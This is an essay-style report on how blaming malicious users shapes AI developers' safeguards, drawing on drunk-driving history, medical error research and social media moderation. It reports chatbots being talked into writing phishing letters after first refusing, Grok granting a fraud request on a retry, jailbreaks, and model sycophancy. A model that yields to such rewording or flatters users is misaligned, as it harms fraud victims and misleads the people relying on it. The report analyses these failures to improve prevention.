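# How blaming malicious users shapes what AI developers build and measure

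## Misuse, model failure and structural harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play a part in many kinds of harm. Criminals use them to write scam messages, and chatbots give bad advice to people who asked in good faith. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, come from the combined effect of many uses. When something goes wrong, AI companies often blame a malicious user. They are frequently right, but this explanation may also affect what they do next, because companies tend to choose a fix that addresses the cause they have named.

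### Accidents, misuse and structure

By the late 2010s, most people working on AI policy divided AI's risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division missed a great deal. They described misuse as people using AI unethically, and the clearest cases are malicious, such as forging a video to disrupt politics. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. People worried about misuse discuss how to keep dangerous capabilities away from unethical users, while people worried about accidents try to make systems more robust and easier for humans to inspect.

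Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that people who focus on misuse and people who focus on model failure both look only at the last link in the causal chain. Both groups assume that the harm would have been prevented if a single agent, such as a criminal with too much access or a careless engineer, had behaved better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations, changing any one agent's behaviour would barely reduce the risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. The "structural" perspective they proposed examines the incentives and competitive pressures around a technology, which correspond to the slope.

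AI can change the situation in which people act. If better data analysis let one state track another's hidden nuclear missiles, the second state might feel pressed to escalate early in a crisis, even without any accident or misuse. Existing pressures can also shape AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

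Model failure is harm that comes from how the model itself (the trained program at the core of an AI system) behaves, with no ill intent on the user's part. It includes plain errors and misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. The term is more neutral than "accident". When Whittlestone and a co-author used the Uber crash as an example of an accident with structural causes in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a reader objected that the engineers must have known they were making the car less safe. Structural harm comes from incentives, competition or the combined effect of many users and systems, and fixing one user or one model would not prevent it.

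The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides the emerging risks of AI in much the same way, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Such neat categories can mislead, though. Whittlestone and a co-author stress that structure is primarily a way of looking at a risk, whether or not it is also a separate category, and that a single event can have ill intent, incompetence and bad incentives among its causes.

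### Six mechanisms of harm

Mia Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides AI harms more finely in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025). Hoffmann identified six mechanisms from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reported harms, then checked them against a new random sample of 200.

Three of the mechanisms are intentional, and they differ in who intends the harm. In harm by design, the developer intends it, as with apps built to make fake nude images of real people. In misuse, only the user does, as when members of the forum 4chan used ElevenLabs software in 2023 to make hateful voice impersonations of celebrities. In attacks on AI systems, someone interferes with the system itself, often with a jailbreak, an input written to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse.

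The first unintentional mechanism is AI failure, which covers errors, malfunctions and bias. In Arkansas, an algorithm miscalculated the hours of home care owed to more than 19% of the disabled people in a state programme. Failures of human oversight occur when the person meant to catch such errors does not. Voice-recognition software that checked an English test for British visas marked 97% of recordings as suspicious, yet human reviewers declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas as a result. Integration harm, the last of the six mechanisms, can occur even when a system works as intended. Starbucks used scheduling software that matched shifts to predicted customer traffic, which left staff with unpredictable hours and incomes.

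Hoffmann defines misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. This definition is narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's and suits questions about developers better, because it separates users who defy the developer's wishes from users who share them. Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and counts doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. Hoffmann still could not tell misuse from harm by design in 48 of the 200 sampled incidents, because outsiders often cannot see which model is behind a harmful product.

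AI failures were the largest group in Hoffmann's sample, with 89 incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) classified 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026 and put 43% of them under malicious actors and misuse, against 13% under AI system safety and failures. The two results conflict less than they seem to. *Whose Risks Count?* has separate headings for discrimination and for misinformation, much of which Hoffmann would count as AI failure, and about two thirds of its incidents come from a monitor that groups news reports. Both counts depend on what journalists find worth reporting, and slow harms, such as what heavy reliance on AI does to education, rarely appear as incidents. Neither ranking deserves much weight, but companies that often talk about misuse are plainly describing a large, real problem.

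### Where a developer can act

A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop people from using a model to cause harm. Developers add safeguards at several points, and at most of these they can also address harms that involve no malicious user.

Training shapes what a model does when nothing else intervenes. Developers have people rate a model's answers and train it towards the ones they prefer. They also write attacks on their own models and train the models to resist them. Training can also improve how a model responds to users in trouble. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes work with a crisis-support organisation on how the company's chatbot, Claude, should respond to people who talk about self-harm. But training can introduce faults such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. *International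 AI Safety Report 2026* traces sycophancy to human ratings.

Classifiers, also called filters, are programs that score a model's inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless and can block them. They are separate from the model, so a developer can add one without retraining it. Anthropic runs several at a time, each designed to detect one kind of violation. When one detects a violation, the company can steer the model's answer with extra instructions or, in a few kinds of cases, stop the model from answering.

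In abuse detection, developers monitor accounts and conversations to find and remove people who break the rules, so the focus moves from the single answer to the account behind it. Anthropic's measures include warnings, account closures and blocking fraudulent sign-ups. This safeguard fits the malicious user more closely than any other, but a ban does nothing for someone the model has misled. Anthropic also uses monitoring more widely, grouping conversations by topic to study how people use Claude and how it affects them emotionally.

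Product design covers what the product offers, to whom and with what warnings. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic and an outside institute looked for cases in which Claude might give voters outdated information, a problem that involved no misuse. Anthropic then added a banner pointing to authoritative sources. Design also matters in cars. Hoffmann reports that US safety investigators found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system had handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact.

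Managers choose the release date, the safety budget and how easily a stranger can open an account, and competition affects each choice. The pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Uber's engineers were under similar pressure when they made their decision about the brake. Anthropic's list of tasks for its Safeguards team does not include release dates or growth targets.

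### One fraud, three explanations

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for letters that appear to come from a bank. The model does not refuse, and the letters it writes are convincing. Some months earlier, the company had weakened its checks on new accounts to grow faster. Customers of the bank lose money. Three people inside the company might explain the loss as follows.

| Attribution | Why it is true | Fix | Measure of success | Responsible team |
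|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: a criminal abused the chatbot | Without the intent to defraud there would have been no letters | Close the account and keep its owner from returning | Fraudulent accounts closed, and how quickly | Trust and safety, the department that writes and enforces rules on user conduct |
| Model failure: the chatbot should not have written the letters | It wrote in a real bank's name without a question or a refusal | Retrain the model | Share of fraudulent requests refused, and of honest requests wrongly refused | Model training and testing |
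| Structure: the race for customers made the fraud easy | The weaker checks let the fraudster in, and growth was the reason for them | Restore the checks, and change the targets or market rules that rewarded dropping them | Money lost to fraud through all competing chatbots | Senior management, together with regulators |

The example is invented, but most of it has a real counterpart. In 2025 Reuters reporters tested six leading chatbots for *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, and four of them produced fake messages from major US banks or the US tax authority. Unlike the model in the example, the chatbots refused at first. The companies' responses fall in the first two rows of the table. Anthropic mentioned suspending or closing accounts, Google retrained its model, and OpenAI cited both its model's refusals and investigators who cut off violators. A comment from Steven Adler, a former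 OpenAI safety researcher, is closer to the third row. He told Reuters that the company with the loosest rules has an edge in attracting users. He was talking about restrictions in general, and Reuters did not report that any company had loosened its account checks.

The second row is the most open to dispute. Strictly, a model failure involves no ill-intentioned user, so the fraud is a mixed case, and the model's share of the harm is whatever a better-behaved model would have prevented. That may not be much. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a model lacks the context to judge what a text is for. An honest bank employee might ask for the same letter, and a model trained to refuse the fraudster will also refuse the employee. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely on email scanners and lists of known fraudulent web addresses to stop the fraud later.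 Their argument is a good reason not to expect refusals to stop fraud, but it does not fully excuse the model. Reuters found that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, refused an openly fraudulent request, then granted it a few minutes later in a new conversation. The wording was the same and the purpose was plain both times, so missing context cannot explain the difference.

In the third row, closing one account leaves the weak checks in place for the next fraudster. If the company restores stronger checks and its rivals do not, it may lose customers, and the fraudsters can move to a rival. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point about single agents applies here to companies as well as criminals.

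The three repairs also call for different skills. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, separates intentional attacks from unintentional failures on the grounds that threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) pairs intentional harm with customer checks, disrupting malicious use and stronger security. It pairs unintentional harm with accountability and failure analysis. Success with one repair may not help with another. For example, a trust and safety team can close twice as many accounts as it did the year before while three times as many fraudsters get through the sign-up page.

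### What bad-actor framing is

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard account of framing in 1993. He wrote that framing something means picking out some aspects of it and making them more prominent, to promote a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy (quoted in *Selection and Salience*). Frames can also draw attention away from what they leave out.

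Bad-actor framing describes a technology's harms as caused mainly by people who use it with ill intent, and treats the technology itself as otherwise sound. A statement must do both to meet the definition. A company that announces "a criminal used our chatbot for fraud and we have closed the account" has only mentioned misuse. If it adds that the model should have refused, it has moved away from the framing. "Our chatbot is safe; the trouble is the criminals who abuse it" meets the definition. A statement that meets the definition can still be true. If the model had refused repeatedly, the account checks had been strict, and the fraudster had got through with a stolen identity and an ingenious jailbreak, ill intent would have been the main cause.

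Some statements resemble bad-actor framing without being examples of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that in misuse the system may work exactly as designed while human intent creates the risk, but it presents misuse as one class of risk alongside misalignment and systemic effects. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* criticises an "individualized framing" in which blame would likely fall on the user's unethical conduct rather than on the system's capabilities and inadequate guardrails, which is a reasonable description of bad-actor framing. The article quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on giving adult users freedom and trusting them to be responsible, but his remark is not an example of that framing because it attributes no harm to anyone.

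The claim to test is that bad-actor framing steers AI developers' money, staff and testing towards stopping malicious users and away from preventing model failures and structural harms. A company might concentrate on malicious users for other reasons. Misuse is common, and Hoffmann points out that an identifiable culprit allows a targeted response, whereas unintentional harms usually need several measures and more people to carry them out.

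## How blaming a user decides who must act

In the invented bank fraud, each explanation of the loss made a different team responsible for the fix. Sociologists have found the same link between cause and responsibility in older problems, especially road deaths. For much of the twentieth century, Americans argued about whether drivers or cars were to blame, and their answer determined whether police or engineers had to act.

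### The killer drunk

In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield examined how drunk driving became a problem of bad drivers. Gardella (2009) explains in *Boire ou conduire*, a review of the book's French translation, that Gusfield separated causal responsibility, which falls on whoever people see as the source of a problem, from political responsibility, which falls on the public institutions that have to solve it. Gusfield also wrote of "ownership", a group's power to shape how the public defines a problem. Such a group can promote one cause over others, and the chosen cause then suggests a remedy and someone to carry it out.

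From the 1920s, the National Safety Council and its allies spread the theory that crashes come mainly from how individuals behave. On that theory, a drunk driver's crash is a matter for the police and the courts. Gardella points out that one could also ask why a car will start for a drunk driver. The driver was drunk on either view, but on this one carmakers would have a duty to act, because they could connect a breath tester to the ignition.

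Gusfield called the usual account a "drama of individualism" with the "killer drunk" at its centre. Moore (2017) writes in *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research* that this account blamed accidents on the motorist's moral failings and overlooked social institutions and physical surroundings. The account also affected research. Gardella reports Gusfield's complaint that accident researchers kept testing for the influence of alcohol but rarely studied the driver's age and experience or the type of road. If bad-actor framing influences what AI developers measure, it would do so in much the same way.

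The researchers were right that alcohol causes crashes, though. Homel reports in *Drinking and Driving* that a blood alcohol level of 0.08, a common legal limit, multiplies the risk of a crash by ten. Gusfield objected that people had picked one real cause from several and treated the choice as obvious, but he did not deny that alcohol caused crashes or that someone should do something about it.

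People can blame one party for a problem and expect another to fix it. Kim and Telleen found in *Talking about School Bullying* that American news reports mentioned victims and their families most often as causes of bullying. For solutions, the reports focused on schools and teachers and mentioned bullies and their families least, even though bullies are the obvious culprits. Similarly, a company that blames malicious users could still accept that it must fix the problem itself.

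### From careless drivers to safer cars

The historian Peter Norton divides American traffic safety into four periods, which UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States* summarises. At first, when most people still walked, the public blamed drivers for hitting pedestrians. From the 1920s, safety campaigners relied on engineering, education and enforcement, and blamed reckless drivers, badly designed roads and "jaywalkers", pedestrians who had failed to learn that streets were now for cars. In the 1960s, as annual deaths passed 50,000, attention moved to vehicle design. Emphasis on the driver's responsibility returned in the 1980s.

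The lawyer Ralph Nader did much to bring about the change of the 1960s. He distinguished the cause of a crash from the cause of the injuries. A driver's mistake might cause a collision, but passengers were injured when they then hit the inside of the car, which the manufacturer had designed. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in November 1965. According to Lecker (2021), it led to federal safety rules for cars, and President Lyndon Johnson signed two traffic safety laws the following year.

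Engineers call a car crash-worthy if it protects its occupants in a collision. *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) describes how some safety advocates promoted devices to compensate for "irresponsible" human actions. These advocates did not need to show that drivers were blameless, because a padded dashboard protects passengers even when the driver is reckless.

In the early 1980s, American politicians again turned their attention to killer drunks. The New York Review of Books reported that state legislators had introduced almost four hundred bills on drunk driving in a single year, and that President Ronald Reagan had promised to "get these killers off our roads". Congress offered grants to states that adopted specified punishments. *The Law and Drunk Driving*, by the sociologist H. Laurence Ross (1992), calls this view the dominant paradigm. In it, irresponsible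 drunks kill innocent victims, and the criminal courts should punish the drunks and deter others. Ross contrasted it with a challenging paradigm, in which drunk driving is the predictable result of a society where people drink for fun and have to drive home. He noted that most people killed in these crashes are the drunk drivers themselves.

Homel reviewed the evidence and concluded that tougher penalties, the main remedy of the dominant paradigm, "show no promise at all". Random breath testing, in which police stop large numbers of motorists whether or not they suspect them of anything, worked very well in Australia. Each extra thousand tests a day brought a 6% fall in daily serious accidents, and the improvement lasted. When Britain introduced a legal alcohol limit in 1967, serious accidents at night and at weekends also fell sharply, but the effect wore off within a few years as drivers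 realised that the police were unlikely to catch them.

Ross also reports Homel's theory that New South Wales succeeded because it had no equivalent of Mothers Against Drunk Driving, an American campaign group that pressed for the arrest and punishment of offenders. Homel thought such groups could distract from the much larger number of drivers who were not breaking the law but might do so later. If Homel was right, a focus on offenders can displace a more effective measure. But this is one researcher's reading of one state's success, and other researchers in Ross's review credited the campaigners with getting useful laws passed and enforced.

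Leonard Evans, a physicist who worked for many years at General Motors, draws nearly the opposite lesson in *The dramatic failure of US safety policy* (2004). He argues that Nader's focus on vehicles led to unnecessary deaths. Between 1979 and 2002, annual road deaths fell by 16% in the United States, against 46% in Britain, 50% in Canada and 51% in Australia. Evans estimates that about 200,000 fewer Americans would have died if the country had kept pace. He is particularly scathing about airbags. In 1977 the federal safety agency justified making them compulsory with an estimate that they would cut the risk of death by 40% for people not wearing seat belts, but the later estimate was 12%.

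The gap between countries is large, but the comparison cannot show what caused it, and Evans admits that the explanation rests on personal judgement. The explanation also fits poorly with the 1980s, when American politicians were demanding harsher treatment of drunk drivers. Homel's figures on how widely police tested ordinary drivers may reconcile the two. In 1999, 82% of Australian motorists said that the police had stopped them for a breath test at some time, against 29% in the United States. Evans may therefore be right that the United States neglected drivers' behaviour, even though many people there blamed drivers.

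### Blaming the person or the system

Medicine has had a similar argument about its own mistakes. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) distinguished two ways of explaining them. The person approach attributes the errors of nurses, surgeons and others in direct contact with patients to forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness. Managers who take this approach respond with retraining, disciplinary measures and more written procedures. The system approach assumes that people will make mistakes even in the best organisations, so after an accident, investigators ask how and why the defences failed.

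Reason, a psychologist, compared those defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, procedures and trained staff each stop most hazards, but each has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are "active failures", the unsafe acts of people on the spot. Others are "latent conditions", weaknesses that designers and managers created earlier, such as understaffing or an alarm nobody trusts. Reason thought that nearly all accidents involve both. At Chernobyl, operators broke the rules and switched off one safety system after another. Reason warned against ending the inquiry there, because such acts almost always have earlier causes higher up in the organisation.

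Reason thought people keep blaming individuals partly because it is more satisfying than blaming an institution. It also suits managers, who want to separate a worker's unsafe act from any failing of their own. *In Defence of the Human Factor* applies the point to computer security, where companies often blame a breach on an employee who made a mistake. It borrows the idea of an "acceptable" cause, one that an organisation can correct at a tolerable cost and in a tolerable time. Dismissing an employee meets that standard, but repairing a patchy computer network may not. Closing a fraudster's account appeals to an AI company for the same reason.

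Reason's approach needs adjusting before it applies to malicious users, because it mainly concerns people who meant well. In aircraft maintenance, for example, investigators judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless. Reason accepted that some acts are egregious, and thought a safe organisation needs a shared understanding of where blame begins. A fraudster is clearly to blame. But a weakness in a company's defences lets in a saboteur as easily as an honest mistake, so it is still worth asking why the defences failed when someone deliberately got past them.

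### The argument behind bad-actor framing

Bad-actor framing has an argument behind it, although people rarely set it out in full:

1. The harm needed a malicious choice.
2. Whoever makes that choice is responsible for the harm.
3. Prevention should aim at whoever is responsible.
4. So prevention should aim at finding and stopping malicious users.

Social media companies used a version of this argument before chatbots existed, and it is now central to some lawsuits against AI companies. Each step sounds reasonable, so it helps to examine each one separately.

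Many harms do require a malicious choice. The bank fraud did, but it also required a compliant model and weak account checks. Showing that one cause was necessary does not show that the others were unimportant. The argument also does not apply to harms that involved no malicious choice, such as the miscalculated care hours in Arkansas. A company that blames bad actors for its technology's harms in general wrongly extends the argument to these cases.

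The person who makes the malicious choice is responsible for it, but that doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility. If a bank leaves its vault open overnight and someone robs it, the robber is fully guilty, and the bank is still at fault for leaving the vault open.

The weakest step is the claim that prevention should target whoever is responsible. In Gusfield's terms, it moves from causal to political responsibility without a reason. Prevention depends on whose conduct we can still change, and that may not be the person most to blame for what has happened. A fraudster working from another country under a stolen identity deserves most of the blame but may be almost impossible to reach. The manager deserves less blame but could restore the account checks this week.

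The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a different rule in 1970, that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Sometimes that is the victim, who could have stayed at home or distrusted every letter from the bank, but it seems unfair to give victims the duty for that reason. So blame should have some influence on who must prevent harm. This is a reason to spare victims, but it gives little reason to spare a company that sells the product and profits from it.

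The conclusion is also ambiguous. If it means that companies should make some effort to stop malicious users, hardly anyone would disagree. If it means that most of the effort should go there, the argument also needs the empirical premise that pursuing culprits prevents more harm than the alternatives. For drunk driving, this turned out to be true of some measures and false of others.

### Neutral tools and a bad lock

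People who accept the argument often think of technology as neutral. The best-known version of this view is the National Rifle Association's slogan, which Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* quotes as "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." The philosopher Joseph Pitt (2014) defended this view in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, reconstructs his defence in two premises: if a technology embodied moral values, we should be able to identify them by observation, and we cannot. Pitt's conclusion is that technologies embody no moral values. He defined a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs they prefer, and a gun cannot endorse anything.

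Heyndels replies that Pitt has confused a value with the act of endorsing it. Fairness is a value whether or not anyone is endorsing it. Heyndels also thinks that we can observe values in technology, because people make artefacts to do something and researchers can find out what. A city bench with spikes to keep homeless people from sleeping on it is an easy case. A Hewlett-Packard camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's is a harder one, because its makers had no bad intention. Heyndels argues that they may still be responsible, since ignorance can be blameworthy when a new product will reach many people.

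Langdon Winner, a political theorist, had made the best-known case against neutrality in 1980. He wrote that the planner Robert Moses had ordered bridges over Long Island's parkways that were too low for buses, which kept out poor and black people who did not own cars. Later writers have disputed the evidence about Moses's motives, as Heyndels notes, but Winner's argument does not depend on the bridges. He also described a tomato-harvesting machine that favoured large farms and put many small growers out of business, although nobody had plotted that result. He argued more generally that a design can settle who gains and who loses before anyone decides how to use it.

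The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that a person with a gun is a different agent from the same person without one. Someone who wanted only to hurt an enemy may end up killing them if they have a gun. Latour therefore attributed the action to the person and the gun together, and rejected both the gun lobby's slogan and the opposite claim that guns kill people. His account describes well how tools change what people do, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do next, since no court can punish a gun. Heyndels assigns responsibility only to people, including those who made the tool.

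Suppose a company sells a front-door lock that any key will open, under terms of sale that forbid burglary. A burglar opens one with his own house key and steals the silver. Pitt could say that the lock has no values and that the burglar is to blame, and he would be right about the burglar. But Pitt's thesis is about objects, not the people who design and sell them, so it does not show that the company did nothing wrong.

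Winner's approach focuses on the lock's design, which lets anyone in regardless of the terms. Latour's approach suggests that the lock may even turn some people into burglars, because someone who would never have learned to pick a lock may be tempted to try a key. The clause against burglary protects nobody, because burglary was already a crime and the burglar never agreed to the terms.

When an AI company tells the public that its model refuses to help with fraud, it is responsible for whether that safeguard works, just as a lock maker is responsible for whether its locks work. The company could fairly object that the chatbot itself is more like a kitchen knife, since people use it for ordinary tasks such as writing letters, and we do not expect knife makers to prevent stabbings. This objection is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model cannot tell what a text is for. It is reasonable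 for the general product, but it does not cover the safeguards.

### When the culprit adapts

The best defence of bad-actor framing starts from the fact that criminals, unlike careless drivers, look for ways around safeguards. Drivers may take a few more risks in a safer car, but they are not trying to get hurt. A fraudster whom a chatbot refuses will reword the request, try a competitor's chatbot or split the job into innocent-looking pieces. Reason compared unsafe acts to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many you swat, and recommended draining the swamp, meaning fixing the conditions that produce them. Criminals adapt to such fixes, so a design that worked last year may fail this year, and someone has to keep watching what they do and, in some cases, catch them.

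Drunk driving offers some support for this defence, since it makes sense to go after a few determined people when they cause a large share of the harm. Homel reports that hard-core drinkers are about 1% of the drivers on the road but more than a quarter of the drivers killed. Many of them have a history of violence and other crime, and Homel doubts that ordinary measures will reach them. Losing a licence, the closest equivalent to an account ban, is generally the only punishment that reduces reoffending, and even people who keep driving without one tend to drive more carefully.

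The main problem with acting only on known offenders, as Homel also notes, is that most serious alcohol-related crashes involve drivers with no earlier drink-driving conviction, so the policy comes too late for most victims. It is an open question whether AI misuse follows the same pattern, but a company can hardly ban a user before it notices something wrong.

The adaptation argument also counts against some ways of pursuing people. A fraudster whose account is closed can open another much more easily than they can get a new driving licence. If criminals adapt to whatever a company does, the argument favours measures that are hard to escape, such as arrest or strong identity checks, far more than a simple ban, and identity checks are themselves a design change. So the defence succeeds for harms that depend on determined people whom someone can identify and stop. It does not justify leaving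 the rest of the system as it is, because fixing the easy routes leaves the company's investigators with fewer criminals to chase.

### The same criticism applied to AI

Suvradip Maitra and two co-authors brought this line of criticism to AI in their November 2025 Tech Policy Press essay on "individualized framing", which they compare to blaming climate change on people's shopping. ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. They read this notice as quietly shifting the work of checking to the user. Replika, an AI companion app, warns that its AI is not equipped to give advice. Maitra and the co-authors ask why an app misleading enough to need such warnings is freely available to teenagers.

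They are careful not to excuse misuse. They claim that individual and systemic explanations compete for limited public attention, and that moral criticism of individuals often crowds out political action. The evidence they cite comes from climate debates, so it gives a reason to look for the same effect in AI companies but does not show that it exists there. Most of their examples also concern users who are too trusting or use AI too freely. These users resemble Reason's tired nurse more than a fraudster, which strengthens the case for redesigning the product around them.

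In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, fears that the term "AI safety" will reduce politics to audits, evaluations and risk reports, while the surveillance and the weakening of workers' power that make AI profitable go unchallenged. Chen compares this with an episode in the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. In the 1940s, President Harry Truman's administration wanted to protect black Americans from white mobs and defined their right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this definition made lawful violence look legitimate. Reformers then put their effort into modernising the police. They could question whether the state followed its procedures but had little room to challenge state violence itself.

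Chen's criticism is broader than bad-actor framing, because "safety" also covers model failures, and he offers a historical parallel rather than evidence about AI companies. Still, the parallel fits the word "misuse" fairly well. Describing the trouble with a technology as misuse implies that its ordinary use is fine and needs no examination. That inference is as weak as the one about lawful violence, since the scheduling software at Starbucks caused harm in ordinary use.

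### Three questions for any case

To separate the causes in a particular case, it helps to ask whether the harm would still have happened without the ill intent, with a better-behaved model, or under different incentives. Each "no" identifies something the harm depended on, and a single case can produce more than one.

The bank fraud depended on ill intent. It probably depended on the model and the incentives too, although the fraudster might have written the letters alone, used another chatbot or got past stricter checks with better false papers. In Arkansas, nobody meant any harm, so the missing care did not depend on ill intent, and a correct algorithm would have prevented the miscalculation. The Starbucks schedules would have caused trouble even with no ill intent and with software that worked perfectly. Only different incentives might have prevented it, since managers under less pressure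 to match staffing to customer traffic could have used the same software to plan steadier shifts.

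## How social media companies came to police bad actors

Internet companies had spent more than twenty years finding and removing abusive users before AI chatbots became popular. They began with spam, the unwanted advertising that was filling email inboxes by the late 1990s. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham helped to popularise filters that learned from examples. These filters counted how often each word appeared in spam and in ordinary mail, then used the counts to estimate the probability that a new message was spam. Engineers had to retrain the filters as spammers misspelled words and added ordinary text to get past them.

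Blaming bad actors makes sense for spam because the sender means to abuse the service, almost nobody wants the message, and the email provider earns nothing by delivering it. It is less convincing when a company earns money from the abuse or helps to spread it.

### Rules and moderators

Companies that let strangers trade with each other needed staff as well as filters. Around 2000, eBay was among the first to call the staff who dealt with fraudulent sellers "trust and safety". Social networks adopted the name, but their rules had to cover much more than fraud. According to the legal scholar Kate Klonick, Facebook's moderators worked in 2009 from about a page of things to delete, until an employee, Dave Willner, wrote a far longer set of rules.

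In *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie argued that moderation is central to what social media companies sell, although they present it as peripheral. He pointed out that platforms recommend and promote posts as well as remove them, and that all of these choices shape what people see. Trust and safety departments mostly handled removal, while engineers elsewhere in the company built the software that recommended posts.

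Sarah T. Roberts interviewed content moderators for *Behind the Screen* (2019). Many were poorly paid contractors who reviewed disturbing images and videos, and Roberts argued that their hidden work protected the companies' brands. A moderator can decide whether a post breaks a rule, but someone else has to examine why the recommendation software showed it to a million people.

### After the 2016 election

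During the 2016 US election campaign, staff at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", posed as Americans on social media to inflame political arguments. Many of their posts would have been acceptable from a real American. François and douek write in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* that the affair exposed a "troll-shaped blind spot" in content moderation. Under heavy pressure from the public and regulators, social media companies wrote new policies and began to publish regular reports on the networks they removed.

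In testimony to Congress in April 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for not doing enough to stop people from using the company's tools for harm, such as fake news, foreign interference in elections and hate speech. He described the contest with Russian operatives as an arms race and promised to have more than 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of the year. Zuckerberg blamed bad actors for these harms but accepted that Facebook had to stop them. This framing favoured hiring more reviewers and detecting more offenders.

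That year Facebook also popularised the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for what the Russians had done. It applied the term to groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Facebook could then remove a network without ruling on whether its posts were true. Kalenský, who writes about disinformation, explains that this let companies dismiss the complaint that they were acting as a "Ministry of Truth". The approach also had a principled basis. Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC* reports that a transatlantic group of experts advised policymakers to concentrate on bad actors and deceptive behaviour, because much of what people call fake news may be lawful speech.

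The "ABC" in that title is a scheme by the researcher Camille François, who divided disinformation into manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. François observed in 2019 that the American public mostly argued about actors, technology companies had invested in regulating behaviour, and governments worried about content. According to Brookings, the scheme has informed the way many of the biggest technology companies deal with disinformation. Brookings also published a proposal by Alexandre Alaphilippe to add a D, for distribution. Unlike the first three categories, which describe what users bring to a platform, distribution depends heavily on the platform's own software.

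The legal scholar evelyn douek thought Facebook's category of "coordinated inauthentic behavior" was vague. "Coordination and authenticity are not binary states but matters of degree," douek wrote in a Slate article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020). Most online content is designed to game the algorithms a little, and douek expected all sorts of people to exploit the ambiguity.

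In *What Even Is 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior' on Platforms?*, McGregor (2020) describes how in September 2020 Facebook and Twitter removed accounts linked to Turning Point Action, a conservative American group. The group's supporters had posted coordinated messages that cast doubt on the election and played down Covid-19. But McGregor points out that political campaigns routinely ask supporters to coordinate their posts.

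Facebook drew a firmer line by limiting its definition to operations that used fake accounts. The company acknowledged that this excluded many deceptive efforts, the Columbia Journalism Review reports. Real people can also unknowingly spread an operation's material. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, a 2019 study by Kate Starbird and others, examined how organised operations mix with the spontaneous behaviour of online crowds. Banning the fake accounts removes the organisers, but the genuine users they persuaded may keep posting.

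*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* summarises a later criticism by Hurcombe (2025), who reads the announcements of Meta (called Facebook until 2021) as placing responsibility outside the company. On this reading, the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" draws attention away from the platform's design and from genuine but fiercely partisan accounts. This is a plausible account of what the announcements emphasise, but a study of public statements cannot establish how the company divided its budget.

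### Prevalence and proactive rate

Facebook also needed to show that its enforcement was working. In May 2018 it began to publish numbers on how it enforced its rules, and two of them became especially prominent. The first is the proactive rate:

Proactive rate = items the company acted on before any user reported them ÷ all items it acted on

Zuckerberg had used a figure like this when he testified to senators that Facebook's AI systems flagged 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material Facebook removed, before any person saw it. For hate speech, the proactive rate rose from 23.6% when Facebook began reporting it to more than 97% in 2021, according to Facebook (2021).

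A company can have a high proactive rate and still miss a lot of abuse. If it removes 100 posts and found 97 of them before any user complained, its proactive rate is 97%, even if there are another 900 abusive posts that nobody found. Meta's *Proactive rate* acknowledges this, and adds that the rate doesn't measure how many people saw a post before the company removed it. The rate can also rise without any improvement in detection, for example when spammers share ten million copies of a link that Facebook already recognises.

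Facebook considered the second number, prevalence, more important:

Prevalence = views of content that breaks the rules ÷ all views of content

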